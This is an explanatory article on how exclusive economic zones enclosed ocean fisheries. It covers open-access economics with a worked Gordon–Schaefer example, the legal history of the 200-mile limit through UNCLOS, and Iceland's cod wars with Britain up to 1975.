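# Exclusive economic zones and the enclosure of the ocean fishing commons

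## Why open fishing grounds become races

An exclusive economic zone (EEZ) is a stretch of sea reaching up to 200 nautical miles (370 km) from shore. The coastal state alone controls the fish and other resources there, but ships of all states may pass through. EEZs make up about 40% of the ocean, and about 97% of the world's commercial catch comes from them, according to *Property Rights to the World's (Linear) Ocean* (Barrett, 2024). Until the 1970s, most of that water was open to any country's boats. Coastal states enclosed it between 1945 and 1982, largely to get rid of foreign fleets. Economists were then working out why an open fishing ground fills with boats until hardly anyone on it makes money, and some of them concluded that each ground needed an owner.

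The law now divides the sea by distance from the coast. The coastal state has full sovereignty over the territorial sea, a belt up to 12 nautical miles wide. In the EEZ, which lies outside that belt, it has rights only over resources. The high seas lie beyond all national zones, and all states may fish there, but they must conserve the stocks and cooperate with one another. Coastal states also have rights to the seabed of the continental shelf, which in places extends past 200 nautical miles, but those rights don't cover the fish above it.

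### The three-mile rule

Portugal and Spain divided the ocean between them by treaty in 1494, but the rival idea of a free sea gained ground from the early seventeenth century. Under the usual rule by the late eighteenth century, a state controlled only the water that a cannon on its shore could reach, a distance later set at three miles. Beyond that limit, anyone could take any fish in any quantity.

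This did little harm as long as the fish could not run out, and some of the best-informed people of the nineteenth century thought they could not. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, who had served on a royal commission on Britain's sea fisheries in the 1860s, called the cod, herring and mackerel fisheries inexhaustible in his *Inaugural Address* (1883) to a fisheries exhibition in London. He estimated that one square mile of a cod shoal off Norway's Lofoten Islands held at least 120 million fish, while all the Norwegian fisheries took at most 70 or 80 million cod. He also argued that dogfish, whales and birds killed far more fish than fishermen did. He concluded that rules to limit the catch would be useless and would make criminals of poor men for doing what their fathers had done.

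Huxley limited the claim to the fishing methods of the time, and he accepted that people could empty a salmon river or strip an oyster bed. He saw no remedy for oyster beds outside the three-mile limit, because nobody could survey them, watch them, or stop foreign boats from ignoring the rules. Inside the limit, the state could grant a bed to an owner, who would have a reason to look after it. Huxley made most of the argument for the EEZ ninety years early, though he applied it only to shellfish.

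The world catch rose from about 4 million tonnes in 1900 to 20 million in 1950 and 64 million in 1968, according to *The Theory and Practice of International Fishery Development-Management* (Chapman, 1970). Steam and then diesel engines, synthetic nets and onboard freezers let boats work far from home for long periods. Around the end of the nineteenth century, marine scientists had begun to argue that limiting the amount of fishing could, in some fisheries, produce more fish for less work. By 1958 the idea had reached international law. A convention that states drew up in Geneva that year affirmed the right of all states to fish on the high seas and added a duty to conserve the stocks there. None of the 85 states at the conference objected to the duty, but they had no accepted way to divide the fish that conservation would save, and they still had none when Chapman wrote in 1970.

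### Open access and commons with rules

Unless the fish are divided among those who catch them, there is no advantage in holding back. Two US government biologists, Gilbert and O'Malley, described this problem among Alaska's fish canners in a 1919 report, which Karpoff (2021) quotes at length in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*. They wrote that whatever a canner left in the water to spawn, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans". The result is a race to fish, in which boats or whole states catch fish early and invest in more capacity because others will take whatever they leave.

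The Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon began by asking why fishermen were poor. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2023) use archival records in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* to describe his 1951 survey of Prince Edward Island's fishing industry. Landings had not risen in years, though the numbers of men and traps had grown substantially. Gordon's explanation was based on resource rent, which is what a fishery earns above the full cost of fishing it. A farm owner collects the rent of good land and keeps others from farming it, but nobody can keep other boats off an open fishing ground, so any rent attracts newcomers until it is gone. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation was a symptom of the sea yielding no rent.

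Most people know the argument from a later version, Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). In Hardin's example, a herdsman who adds an animal to a pasture open to all keeps all the proceeds from its sale, while all the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing. Each therefore keeps adding animals, and the pasture is ruined for everyone. Hardin also applied the argument to the oceans, blaming the "freedom of the seas" for bringing species after species of fish and whales closer to extinction. The essay does not mention Gordon or the economist Anthony Scott, who had proposed a single owner for each fishery in 1955, although the two usually get credit for the theory, as Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out. Karpoff's more serious objection is that Hardin traced the ruin to individual freedom and a growing population in a limited world, rather than to users' inability to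 exclude one another, as Gordon had. In Gordon's account, two boats are enough to start a race, however small the population.

Hardin's use of the word "commons" has also caused confusion, because many real commons had rules. Common pastures in England and Scotland were open only to farmers attached to a particular estate, according to *What Happens When Common Property Becomes Uncommon?* in *BC Studies*. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made the general case in *Governing the Commons* (1990). *Governing the global fisheries commons* (Paniagua and Rayamajhee, 2024) summarises this line of work, explaining that groups of users have often kept a shared resource in good condition by excluding outsiders, watching one another and punishing members who cheat. Maine's lobster fishery is a standard example. The state had no limit on traps until 1995, yet harvesters followed the rule protecting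 fertile females even where nobody was likely to catch them breaking it, according to YES! Magazine's *Lobster Gangs and Debunking "The Tragedy of the Commons"*. It helps that lobsters are a local stock. Hardin later qualified his wording and, in Econlib's encyclopedia entry *The Tragedy of the Commons*, predicted ruin only for an "unmanaged commons".

An open-access resource is one that anyone may use without limit, unlike a commons whose users have rules and can exclude outsiders. Gordon's "common property" was open access, and so was nearly all sea fishing beyond three miles. Paniagua and Rayamajhee note that waters with formal limits can remain open access in practice if policing them costs too much.

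### The model with numbers

Gordon's 1954 equations included a fish population but did not describe how it grows. The biologist Milner Schaefer added a description of growth in 1957, and economists have used the combined Gordon–Schaefer model ever since.

Let x be the size of the stock in thousands of tonnes. Each year it grows by

0.5x(1 − x/1,000).

The stock grows slowly when it is small, because it has few breeders, and when it is near 1,000, because food and room are running out. Growth peaks at 125 a year, when the stock is 500. Each boat catches 0.001x a year, so its catch falls as the stock falls. Fish sell at $1 million per thousand tonnes. A boat costs $0.2 million a year, including the crew's pay and a normal return on the money invested in it.

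With E boats at work, the stock settles where the yearly catch equals the yearly growth:

0.001Ex = 0.5x(1 − x/1,000), which gives x = 1,000 − 2E.

Every additional boat thus lowers the stock by 2,000 tonnes in the long run. The total catch is 0.001E(1,000 − 2E), or E − 0.002E². Since a thousand tonnes sells for $1 million, that is also the revenue in millions of dollars. Subtracting 0.2E for the boats leaves a profit of

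0.8E − 0.002E².

A sole owner picks the most profitable fleet, which is 200 boats. The stock settles at 600 and the catch at 120. Revenue is $120 million, the boats cost $40 million, and the owner keeps $80 million.

If anyone can join, a 201st boat would catch just under 600 tonnes and clear about $398,000 after costs, so somebody will launch it. It also lowers the stock by 2,000 tonnes, which reduces the annual catch of each of the 200 existing boats by 2 tonnes and loses them $400,000 in all. The sole owner would stop at 200 boats because that loss exceeds the new boat's profit, but the newcomer does not bear it, just as Hardin's herdsman does not bear most of the cost of one more cow. Boats keep arriving until the profit per boat, 0.8 − 0.002E, reaches zero at 400 boats, with a stock of 200,000 tonnes and a catch of 80,000 tonnes. Twice as many boats then land a third less fish, and the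 $80 million from selling it only covers the cost of the boats. The surplus boats are overcapacity, which means more fishing power than is needed to take the catch a stock can sustain.

The same equations show why the freedom to fish could look harmless for so long. Suppose a boat cost $0.9 million a year to run, as it might with poor gear and distant markets. Open access would then draw in only 50 boats and leave a stock of 900, and a sole owner could earn at most $1.25 million a year. As fishing becomes cheaper and more powerful, a sole owner could earn more, so more profit is lost under open access.

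The case that matters most for the law of the sea is between sole ownership and open access, where several states share a stock and each chooses the fleet that earns it the most. A state with half the boats bears half the damage when it adds another, so it stops adding boats later than a sole owner would, but before the fleet reaches its open-access size. As more states share the stock, each bears a smaller share of the damage. Each of n states chooses 400/(n + 1) boats. Barrett derives the same formula for a stock that ranges across many countries' waters, assuming that travelling to the fish costs nothing.

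| Who fishes | Boats | Stock (thousand tonnes) | Catch (thousand tonnes) | Joint profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | 200 | 600 | 120 | 80 |
| Two states | 267 | 467 | 124 | 71 |
| Five states | 333 | 333 | 111 | 44 |
| Ten states | 364 | 273 | 99 | 26 |
| Open access | 400 | 200 | 80 | 0 |

Two states sharing a fishery lose little of the possible profit. They land slightly more fish than a sole owner would, so anyone who judged the fishery by its tonnage would think it was improving. With ten states, two thirds of the possible profit is lost.

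Real fisheries are more complicated than the model. As Karpoff notes, skippers with lower costs than their rivals can keep some rent even under open access. The model also describes only where a fishery settles, and a stock can take years to get there. The direction of the result is more reliable than the exact numbers, and studies of actual fisheries also tend to find fewer fish where more states share them.

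### What a boundary at sea can change

How much a new zone boundary reduces the number of states fishing a stock depends on where the fish live. Some stocks live entirely off one country's coast, and a wide enough zone gives them a single national owner. A shared stock lives in the zones of two or more states, like the anchoveta of Peru and Chile. A straddling stock lives both in a national zone and in the adjacent high seas, like the cod on the outer parts of the Grand Banks off Newfoundland. Highly migratory stocks, above all tuna, cross many zones and the high seas. Barrett points out that if every state fishing such a stock has a coast on its range, enclosure leaves all of them in the fishery and merely forces each to fish in a smaller area. Enclosure reduces the number of states only by shutting out distant-water fleets, which fish far from their home state.

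Suppose ten states fish the stock in the example and a new boundary shuts out eight of them. If the remaining two choose their fleets as before, joint profit rises from $26 million to $71 million. If the boundary shuts out nine, the last state can earn the full $80 million.

The coastal state can keep the gains from enclosure if it limits its own fleet. The calculation treats each state as a single firm that picks a fleet size and sticks to it, but a real state contains many people who might like to buy a boat. Enclosure reduces the number of states that can fish a stock, but it limits the number of boats only if the state that now owns the stock does so. After the nine foreign fleets leave, the incentive to buy a boat grows quickly. The roughly 36 remaining domestic boats each made a profit of about $73,000 in the crowded fishery, and that figure climbs towards $727,000 as the stock recovers.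 If the government admits every citizen who wants a share, domestic boats will keep entering until there are 400 boats again.

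## How coastal states came to control 200 miles of sea, 1945–1982

Before 1945, a state could not lawfully keep foreign boats off fishing grounds more than three miles from its shore unless their governments agreed. From 1886, the United States seized British-owned sealing ships outside this limit in the Bering Sea, where the fur seals that bred on its islands were disappearing. Britain protested, and the two countries went to arbitration, as the legal history *Origins and Evolution of the Exclusive Economic Zone* recounts. The arbitrators ruled in 1893 that the United States did not own the seals and had no right to protect them once they swam beyond three miles. At the request of both governments, they also drew up closed areas, closed seasons and limits on hunting methods that bound both countries.

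At a League of Nations conference in The Hague in 1930, governments could not agree how wide the territorial sea should be. Most governments that wanted powers beyond it were concerned with customs and defence. Only Portugal, Belgium, Iceland and Denmark asked for powers over fishing there.

### Truman's proclamations and the first 200-mile claims

On 28 September 1945, President Harry Truman issued two proclamations. In one he claimed control over the natural resources of the US continental shelf, the shallow seabed that slopes away from the coast. In the other he announced a policy of setting up fish conservation zones in the high seas off American shores. The United States would regulate fishing alone where only Americans had fished, and jointly with other countries where they had fished too. Ships of all nations could still sail through, and other states could set up zones on the same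 terms. Barrett takes that offer as a near admission that the claim would be lawful only if other states accepted it.

Truman acted partly under pressure from domestic oil interests, according to a history by the United Nations division for ocean affairs, and offshore oil drilling was already feasible. His government had consulted twelve other governments in advance. Britain welcomed the claim to the continental shelf and reluctantly accepted the fisheries claim, and few states protested afterwards. The United States then did not declare any fishing zones under the proclamation.

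The claim to the seabed still mattered for fishing, because it showed that a coastal state could control resources far offshore without owning the water. Mexico made its own claim within weeks, and Argentina claimed its shelf and the sea above it in 1946. Off the west coast of South America, the seabed drops steeply close to shore, so Chile, Peru and Ecuador would have gained very little by claiming the shelf. They based their claims on distance instead. Chile declared a 200-mile zone in June 1947, Peru followed that August, and Ecuador did so in 1950.

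Chile and Peru went much further than Truman by claiming national sovereignty over the sea and the seabed, though they promised free navigation. Chile wanted to protect its young whaling industry from more efficient foreign fleets, while Peru and Ecuador expected American tuna boats to arrive off their coasts. In the Santiago Declaration of 1952, the three countries jointly claimed "exclusive sovereignty and jurisdiction" over at least 200 nautical miles of sea. They allowed foreign ships only "innocent and inoffensive passage", a narrower right than free navigation. No other country joined them at the time, and the United States opposed the claims.

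### A whaling company and a misread map

The 200-mile limit had no basis in biology or economics. According to Barrett, it began with a Chilean whaling company that wanted to stop foreign fleets from returning to the waters off Chile after the Second World War. The company would have been content with 50 miles, but its lawyer advised that the claim needed a legal precedent. The one they found, the Declaration of Panama of 1939, was unrelated to fishing. In it, the American republics had marked out a belt of sea around the Americas that was to stay free of fighting.

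The belt was wider than 200 miles. The US State Department had favoured 300 miles and prepared a map. President Franklin Roosevelt pencilled 11 small crosses around the edge and joined them with a ruler, which widened the belt to between 300 and 500 miles. The final declaration gave only the coordinates of his 11 points. Instead of plotting them, the whaling company relied on a map in a Chilean publication that wrongly showed the belt reaching 200 miles from Chile's coast. Chile's president, Gabriel González Videla, accepted the figure without checking it. *The 200-mile limit's origins*, in the trade magazine World Fishing, also traces the number to a map in a magazine article about the declaration.

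### Two conferences without a fishing limit

The first UN Conference on the Law of the Sea met in Geneva in 1958 and adopted four conventions. One confirmed Truman's position on the seabed, giving each coastal state sovereign rights over the minerals of its shelf and over creatures that live fixed to the bottom. None created a fishing zone, so a coastal state could not exclude foreign trawlers from the waters above its shelf once they were beyond its territorial sea. The delegates recognised only that it had a "special interest" in the fish just beyond that limit. It could impose conservation rules there on its own if it had first consulted the other states, the need was urgent, science supported the rules and they did not discriminate against foreigners.

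A second conference met in 1960 to settle the width of the territorial sea and the extent of fishing rights beyond it. The United States and Canada proposed a six-mile territorial sea and exclusive fishing rights for another six miles, but the proposal fell one vote short of the required two-thirds majority. Even if it had passed, foreign boats could still have fished over most of a typical continental shelf, which extends about 30 nautical miles from shore, according to Barrett.

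States then extended their fishing limits without a global treaty. In 1964 a group of European countries agreed to reserve fishing in the first six miles off each coast for the coastal state, and in the next six for that state and any others in the group that had habitually fished there. The United States claimed a 12-mile fishing zone in 1966. By 1972 so many countries had made similar claims that 12 miles looked likely to become the rule.

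### Long-range fleets and new states

A 12-mile limit was little help against the fleets that appeared in the 1960s and early 1970s, because they took most of their fish well beyond it. Their ships could work far from port, using midwater trawls and purse seines (nets that close around a whole school of fish). Some were factory trawlers, which processed the catch on board so they could stay at sea longer.

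UN membership tripled between 1945 and 1978, mainly because of decolonisation, and Barrett counts 61 coastal states that became independent in the years before and during the change in the law. These countries had no loyalty to rules that others had made, and the freedom to fish anywhere was of little use to those without long-range ships. The UN General Assembly had affirmed in 1962 that peoples had permanent sovereignty over their natural resources, and many of the new governments thought this should include the fish off their coasts. Foreign fleets were already overfishing the waters off Africa.

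Latin American governments had meanwhile revived the 200-mile claim. Some, including Brazil in 1970, declared a full territorial sea of that width. The great naval powers were unlikely to accept such claims, because foreign ships have only a limited right of passage through a territorial sea. Uruguay had tried a compromise in 1969, claiming 200 miles but preserving free navigation and overflight in the outer 188, where it regulated fishing.

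Kenya turned this idea into a general proposal in 1972, first at a meeting of Asian and African legal advisers in Lagos and then in draft articles for the UN's Seabed Committee. Each coastal state would have a 12-mile territorial sea and, beyond it, an "exclusive economic zone" up to 200 miles from shore, on much the same terms as today. Caribbean countries adopted a similar plan for a "patrimonial sea" that June. The Organization of African Unity made the economic zone its common position for the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, which opened in 1973.

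States agreed on the 200-mile figure before they agreed on what rights it gave them. In the *San Diego Law Review*, *200-Mile Economic Zone* (1975) distinguished five kinds of 200-mile position, including the full territorial sea that Peru claimed and a zone covering only economic resources. In 1974 the International Court of Justice was still considering much narrower zones. It held that a 12-mile fishing zone had become part of customary international law, the rules that bind states because states follow them believing they are law. It declined to rule on whether a 50-mile zone like Iceland's was valid in general.

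Two years later, in 1976, the countries at the conference's fourth session recognised the right to an exclusive economic zone, and the United States claimed 200 miles for its fisheries. Britain, which had strongly opposed Iceland's 200-mile claim, made its own in 1977. Support for the 200-mile limit grew tenfold between 1972 and 1979, according to Barrett's tally of national claims.

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea largely wrote down what states were already doing about fish. It came into force only in 1994, after a further agreement amended the deep-seabed rules that several industrial countries disliked (Keating-Bitonti 2023, *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS)*). President Bill Clinton submitted it to the Senate that year, but the United States has never ratified it, so the American zone rests on customary international law alone.

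### Why the limit jumped to 200 miles

In Barrett's model, the change was sudden because of how customary law forms. When a state claims more sea, other states can make the same claim, tolerate it or denounce it. The claim becomes law only if enough states adopt it, and it then applies to every state. A government therefore has to weigh what it would gain from its own zone against what it would lose if every other coastal state had one too.

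In the model, each coastal state has a port on the rim of a circular ocean, and a line of sea runs from the port to the centre. Boats can travel along their own line and into other countries' lines, but longer trips cost more. Each state first claims a zone of some width. If the states generally agree on one width, it becomes law for all of them; if not, the old rule stands. Each state then decides how many boats to send and how far.

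If states could take whatever they claimed, each would treat its neighbours' zones as fixed and extend its own as far as possible, until no high seas were left. When states must agree and the fish roam the whole ocean, they prefer to leave the sea open, because zones for everyone would restrict every fleet without removing any from the fishery. When the fish stay near one coast, states still prefer zones, because each gives up fishing off foreign shores but becomes the sole owner of the stock off its own.

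A coastal state gains from a zone only once foreign boats can fish there profitably. In the earlier worked example, a sole owner would keep the stock at 600,000 tonnes, and a boat would catch 600 tonnes a year, worth $600,000. If a foreign boat costs $700,000 a year to run because its home port is far away, it would lose money there, so a zone would keep nobody out. If better engines and onboard freezers cut that cost to $300,000, foreign boats would come, and the coastal state would have a reason to exclude them.

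If these fish are spread evenly from the shore to 100 miles out, a boat in the model that cannot enter part of that range catches proportionately less. With a 10-mile zone, a foreign boat could still earn $540,000, so it would keep coming. With a 50-mile zone, its revenue falls to $300,000 and the trip is no longer worthwhile. A zone of 80, 200 or 300 miles would also keep it away. This is why Barrett expects one large jump rather than a series of small extensions, and why an accidental number could work. States needed a distance that was large enough and that they could all agree on, and Chile's claim had made 200 miles the obvious candidate.

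The actions of France and Spain fit this account well. They claimed zones on their Atlantic coasts but not in the Mediterranean until 2012 and 2013, because matching claims by their neighbours would have confined their own boats. Canada is a more doubtful case. Part of the Grand Banks lies just outside its zone, and foreign boats overfished there for years. In 2002 a Canadian parliamentary committee rejected a proposal to take control of those waters, noting that few countries would benefit directly from such an extension. Barrett calls Canada's restraint strong evidence that custom affects what states do, but fear of a clash with the countries fishing there could also explain it.

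The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner have argued that customary law is just states following their own interests. Barrett's model cannot show whether they are right about coastal fish, because self-interest and customary law both lead to the same zones. The model is also vague about how many states must agree. International lawyers have no formula for this either, and the American claim of 1976 probably counted for more than most.

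Barrett's second version of the model, set in one regional sea, drops the assumption that all states are alike and adds fleets from other oceans. Distant-water states have no coast there, so a zone can only hurt them and they always oppose it. Coastal states want a zone if they gain more from expelling the distant-water fleets than they lose when their neighbours shut them out. That becomes more likely as the number of distant-water states rises, and a lone coastal state always wants a zone. When the two sides disagree, the outcome depends on which is more powerful, and it may not maximize the fishery's total earnings.

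In the early dispute over tuna off South America, the United States wanted regional organisations, rather than coastal states, to regulate the catch. Its chief fisheries diplomat favoured giving the allowed catch to "whoever gets there first", which suited the large American fleet. Coastal states fined American boats and seized their catches, and Washington reimbursed the owners so that they would keep defying the claims. Each government had to act on its own view of the law to keep that view viable. The United States stopped exempting tuna from coastal states' control only in 1991.

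### What the Convention leaves to the coastal state

The Convention gives coastal states firm rights over fish but much looser duties. Under article 56, a coastal state has "sovereign rights" to explore, exploit, conserve and manage the natural resources of its zone. Article 57 limits the zone to 200 nautical miles, measured from a baseline that usually follows the low-water mark. Article 73 lets the coastal state board, inspect and arrest vessels to enforce its fishing laws. It must release them promptly in return for a reasonable bond, and it cannot imprison foreign crews for fishing offences unless the states concerned have agreed otherwise.

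Article 61, on conservation, requires that the coastal state "shall determine the allowable catch" in its zone, according to the text published by InforMEA, a UN treaty portal. The state must take account of the best scientific evidence available to it and make sure that overfishing does not endanger the stocks. The target is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch a stock can support year after year, but the state may adjust it for environmental and economic factors, including the needs of fishing communities.

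This target differs from what a profit-seeking owner would choose. In the worked example, taking the largest sustainable catch of 125,000 tonnes requires 250 boats, while the most profitable fleet has 200. A government can cite economic factors to justify either a larger catch to support jobs in its ports or a smaller one to increase resource rent. Article 61 also requires a limit on the catch but not on the number of boats, so a state can set a sensible total allowable catch and still let its citizens build twice the fleet needed to take it.

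Article 62 requires a coastal state to estimate how much of the allowable catch its own boats can take and to give other states access to any surplus. For example, if the limit is 120,000 tonnes and domestic boats can take 70,000, foreign boats should get the remaining 50,000. But the coastal state both sets the limit and estimates its own capacity, so it can eliminate the surplus by lowering the limit to 70,000 tonnes or reporting that its boats could take all 120,000. Schatz (2023), in *The Settlement of EEZ Fisheries Access Disputes under UNCLOS*, concludes that these two powers together leave the state almost free to admit or refuse foreign boats.

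If the coastal state declares a surplus, it also chooses who gets it. It must consider the needs of developing countries in the region, the losses of countries whose boats have long fished there, and its own economic interests. The article doesn't specify how to weigh these factors. The state may also charge fees, which many poorer countries came to depend on.

Fish stocks that cross boundaries get weaker protection. Under article 63, states that share a stock "shall seek" to agree on how to conserve it. When a stock straddles a coastal state's zone and the adjacent high seas, the coastal state and the states fishing the stock on the high seas have a similar duty, but only for measures in the high-seas part. In both cases, the states don't have to reach an agreement, and the article has no rule for dividing the catch if they fail.

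Article 64 requires states to cooperate over tuna and other highly migratory species, both inside and outside the zones, and to create a regional organisation where none exists. It also preserves the coastal state's other rights and duties in its zone. The United States could therefore cite the duty to cooperate, while coastal states could cite their rights.

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea keeps the high seas open to all states under Article 87 and bars any state from claiming sovereignty over them. Article 116 confirms every state's right to let its nationals fish there, subject to its treaties and to coastal states' interests in stocks that cross the 200-mile limit. Articles 117 and 118 require states to adopt conservation measures for their own nationals and to negotiate with other states that fish the same stocks. Where appropriate, they must set up regional fisheries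 management organisations (RFMOs), treaty bodies that make rules for stocks that states share or fish on the high seas.

Article 119 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea sets much the same target for high-seas stocks as article 61 sets for stocks inside the zones. A coastal state can set a catch limit in its own zone and arrest any boat that breaks it, but on the high seas a fishing vessel normally answers only to the state where it is registered. A catch limit there therefore depends on the consent of each government whose boats fish in the area.

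The negotiators kept most fishing disputes inside the zones away from courts, which might have given these vague duties more force. Under article 297(3), a coastal state does not have to accept a binding ruling on any dispute about its rights over the fish in its zone or how it uses those rights, including how it sets the catch limit, estimates its own fishing capacity and allocates the surplus. Many governments were sensitive about their new rights, and coastal states did not want outside judges reviewing how they used them.

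Another state can demand conciliation if the coastal state has plainly failed to protect its stocks from serious danger, has arbitrarily refused to set a catch limit or estimate its own capacity, or has arbitrarily refused to allocate a surplus it has declared. A panel then hears both sides and recommends a solution. The coastal state must take part but may ignore the recommendations, and the panel may not substitute its judgement for the coastal state's. No state had taken a dispute over fishing in an economic zone to this kind of conciliation when Schatz wrote.

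A 2015 arbitration between Mauritius and Britain over the waters around the Chagos Islands shows how broad the exception is. Britain had created a marine protected area there and banned fishing in it. Schatz reads the award to mean that a fishing ban amounts to setting the allowable catch at zero, which leaves no surplus to share and puts the ban itself outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. The tribunal could still consider the protected area as a wider environmental measure. Disputes about fishing on the high seas can go to binding settlement, but only a few per cent of the world's catch comes from there.

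### Who gained and who lost

The move to 200-mile zones affected almost the whole fishing industry. Distant-water fleets had increasingly dominated fishing within 200 miles of other countries' shores. Under the new zones, coastal states regained much of that fishing and could charge the foreign boats that remained. The main losers were countries that had built fleets to fish off other countries' coasts. Some countries both lost and gained. Britain, for example, lost free access to distant grounds but gained control of a large zone of its own.

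Landlocked states received much less. Article 69 entitles them to an "appropriate part" of the surplus in the zones of coastal states in their region, and article 70 gives similar rights to coastal states whose geography leaves them short of fish. Both rights shrink or vanish if the coastal state declares no surplus, although it must still work with developing states in either group on a fair arrangement. Neither right applies where the coastal state's economy depends overwhelmingly on the fish in its zone. Under article 72, a landlocked state needs the consent of the states concerned to lease its share to a foreign fleet, so a landlocked state without boats generally cannot sell access to fish as a coastal state can.

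Under the Convention, a state that extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf beyond 200 miles must pay a share of their value into an international fund for other countries. Payments begin after five years of production at a site, starting at 1% and rising to 7%, though some developing countries are exempt. Coastal states owe no such payment on the fish in their zones.

Critics called the outcome a grab by states with long coasts, because the size of a zone depends on geography and not on population or need. The United States, France and Australia have the largest zones, and most of France's surrounds its overseas territories. Sweden cannot claim a full 200 miles anywhere because its neighbours are too close, and landlocked Chad has no zone. Arvid Pardo, the Maltese diplomat who had proposed in 1967 that the deep seabed should be the common heritage of mankind, complained that national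 claims had left little of value to share.

The old system had favoured rich countries too, since the fish went to whoever could afford long-range ships. Enclosure let poor coastal countries such as Peru and Senegal exclude those ships or make them pay. Landlocked countries had once been free to fish almost anywhere, though they had no seaports of their own. Now they could claim a share of the surplus fish in their neighbours' waters, but the neighbours decided how large that surplus was.

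## Iceland: the cod wars and the domestic race that followed

Iceland extended its fishing limit from three miles to 200 in four steps between 1952 and 1975. Britain resisted each one, in disputes that newspapers came to call the cod wars. Iceland won all four, and by the end of 1976 British trawlers had left grounds that British boats had fished since the early fifteenth century. Within five years, Icelandic boats were catching more cod there than all countries combined had caught in 1975.

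Few countries have depended as heavily on fish as Iceland. During the cod wars, fishing and its related trades provided roughly a quarter of the country's national income, at least half of its export earnings and about 15% of its jobs, according to Good Authority's *When tiny Iceland did beat England* (2016). Már Elísson, an Icelandic fisheries official, told Iceland Review that boats of all nations had landed an average of 728,000 tonnes of bottom-living fish a year from Icelandic waters over a 16-year period, of which Icelanders caught 52% and foreigners the rest.

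### Four miles, then twelve

Under a 1901 treaty between Britain and Denmark, which then ruled Iceland, British boats could fish up to three miles from the Icelandic coast. Iceland became independent in 1944, gave notice in 1949 that it would end the treaty, and announced a four-mile limit in March 1952. It measured the limit from straight lines drawn across the mouths of its bays, a method the International Court of Justice had approved for Norway the year before. This closed the bays to foreign trawlers and enlarged the protected area from 25,000 to 43,000 square kilometres, according to the political scientist Sverrir Steinsson.

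The British government protested but left the retaliation to the trawling industry, which stopped Icelandic boats from landing fresh fish in British ports. Officials admitted in private that the ban probably broke Britain's treaties and its law on criminal conspiracy, as Jóhannesson (2003) found in *Did he matter?*, a study of the British ambassador's part in the next dispute. Britain had been Iceland's largest export market, and the ban hurt Iceland at first. But in 1953 the Soviet Union agreed to swap oil for fish, American importers took more frozen fillets, and Italy and Portugal bought salted cod. The trawler owners wanted Iceland to promise not to extend its limit again for some years. Iceland refused, and the owners lifted the ban in November 1956. The four-mile limit stayed, with no ceiling on what British boats could catch outside it.

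The UN conference of 1958 ended without an agreed fishing limit, and Iceland announced that it would claim 12 miles from 1 September. It offered to let British trawlers keep fishing inside the new line for three years. Britain refused and sent warships. Frigates guarded boxes of sea for the trawlers to fish in, while Icelandic patrol boats tried to arrest the trawlers. On 2 September Icelandic coastguards boarded one trawler, the *Northern Foam*, and a British frigate took them prisoner. The frigate released them 11 days later in an open boat two miles from shore, according to the chronology in NAT's *12 miles*.

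The settlement of March 1961 gave Britain little more than it had turned down in 1958. Britain accepted the 12-mile limit, and for three years its trawlers could fish in parts of the outer six miles at certain times of year, again with no ceiling on their catch. In return, Iceland agreed to give six months' notice of any further extension and to let either country take a dispute about it to the International Court. Iceland also declared that it would keep working for control of fishing over its whole continental shelf. The British fishing industry was unhappy, but the foreign secretary, Lord Home, replied that NATO's defences in the North Atlantic mattered more than the trawler owners and fishermen of the Humber estuary, where Hull and Grimsby lie (Guðmundsson 2006, *The Cod and the Cold War*).

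### Fifty miles and the International Court

A left-wing coalition took office in Iceland in 1971 after campaigning for a 50-mile limit. It chose 50 miles because the most valuable grounds lay inside that distance and 200 miles would have been harder to defend. In January 1972 Britain offered to hold its catch of bottom-living fish to 185,000 tonnes a year. Iceland would not negotiate on that basis, and the new limit took effect on 1 September.

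Four days later, an Icelandic patrol boat used a cutter, towed behind the ship, that severed the steel cables holding a trawl net. The coastguard had built it during the 12-mile dispute but never tried it. With the cutter, the Icelanders could stop a trawler from fishing without boarding it or firing on it. British crews painted over their ships' names and numbers, fished in convoy and tried to ram the patrol boats. Their government hired three tugs to protect them and used Nimrod patrol aircraft to report where the Icelandic ships were. When the skippers threatened in May 1973 to go home, the government sent in the Royal Navy. Frigates and patrol boats collided repeatedly that summer, and an Icelandic sailor died while repairing his ship after one collision.

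In September Iceland threatened to break off diplomatic relations if the warships had not left by 3 October. NATO's secretary general, Joseph Luns, persuaded Britain to withdraw them on condition that Iceland's leaders came to London for talks. The two governments then made a two-year agreement based on an estimated British catch of 130,000 tonnes a year. Guðmundsson describes this figure as the cod catch, though the agreement refers to the whole British catch. The agreement excluded Britain's largest trawlers and its factory ships, reserved some grounds for small inshore boats and let Iceland close others for a time. Britain still did not recognise the 50-mile limit.

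Britain had meanwhile used its right under the 1961 settlement to go to the International Court. Iceland replied that the settlement had lapsed and that its vital interests were at stake, but it filed no defence and sent nobody to the hearings. In August 1972 the judges issued an interim order that capped Britain's yearly catch at 170,000 tonnes and barred Iceland from enforcing its new limit against British boats. Britain complied, but Iceland began enforcing the limit within weeks.

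In its final judgment in the *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case*, on 25 July 1974, the International Court of Justice found by ten votes to four that Iceland could not hold Britain to the 50-mile limit or exclude its boats from the waters between 12 and 50 miles. The judges accepted that a country so dependent on coastal fishing had "preferential rights" there, which entitled it to a larger share when fish were scarce. But a preference for one country implies that others keep some share, and British boats had fished off Iceland for centuries, with Hull, Grimsby and Fleetwood relying on those grounds. The judges therefore told the two governments to negotiate in good faith over catch limits and shares, and to keep the state of the stocks under review.

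If Iceland and Britain had followed the judgment, they would have managed the fish as joint owners. In the earlier worked example, two states that did this lost only about a tenth of the possible profit. But the judges did not set how many tonnes each country could catch, because only the two governments had the detailed knowledge needed to do so. Iceland had never accepted the Court's authority in the case, and the London agreement gave both sides a reason to put off further talks until late 1975.

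The law was also changing, but the judges said they could not apply rules that the new UN conference had yet to make. They added that their decision would not stop either country from benefiting from later changes in the law. A year after the judgment, Iceland announced a 200-mile limit.

### Two hundred miles

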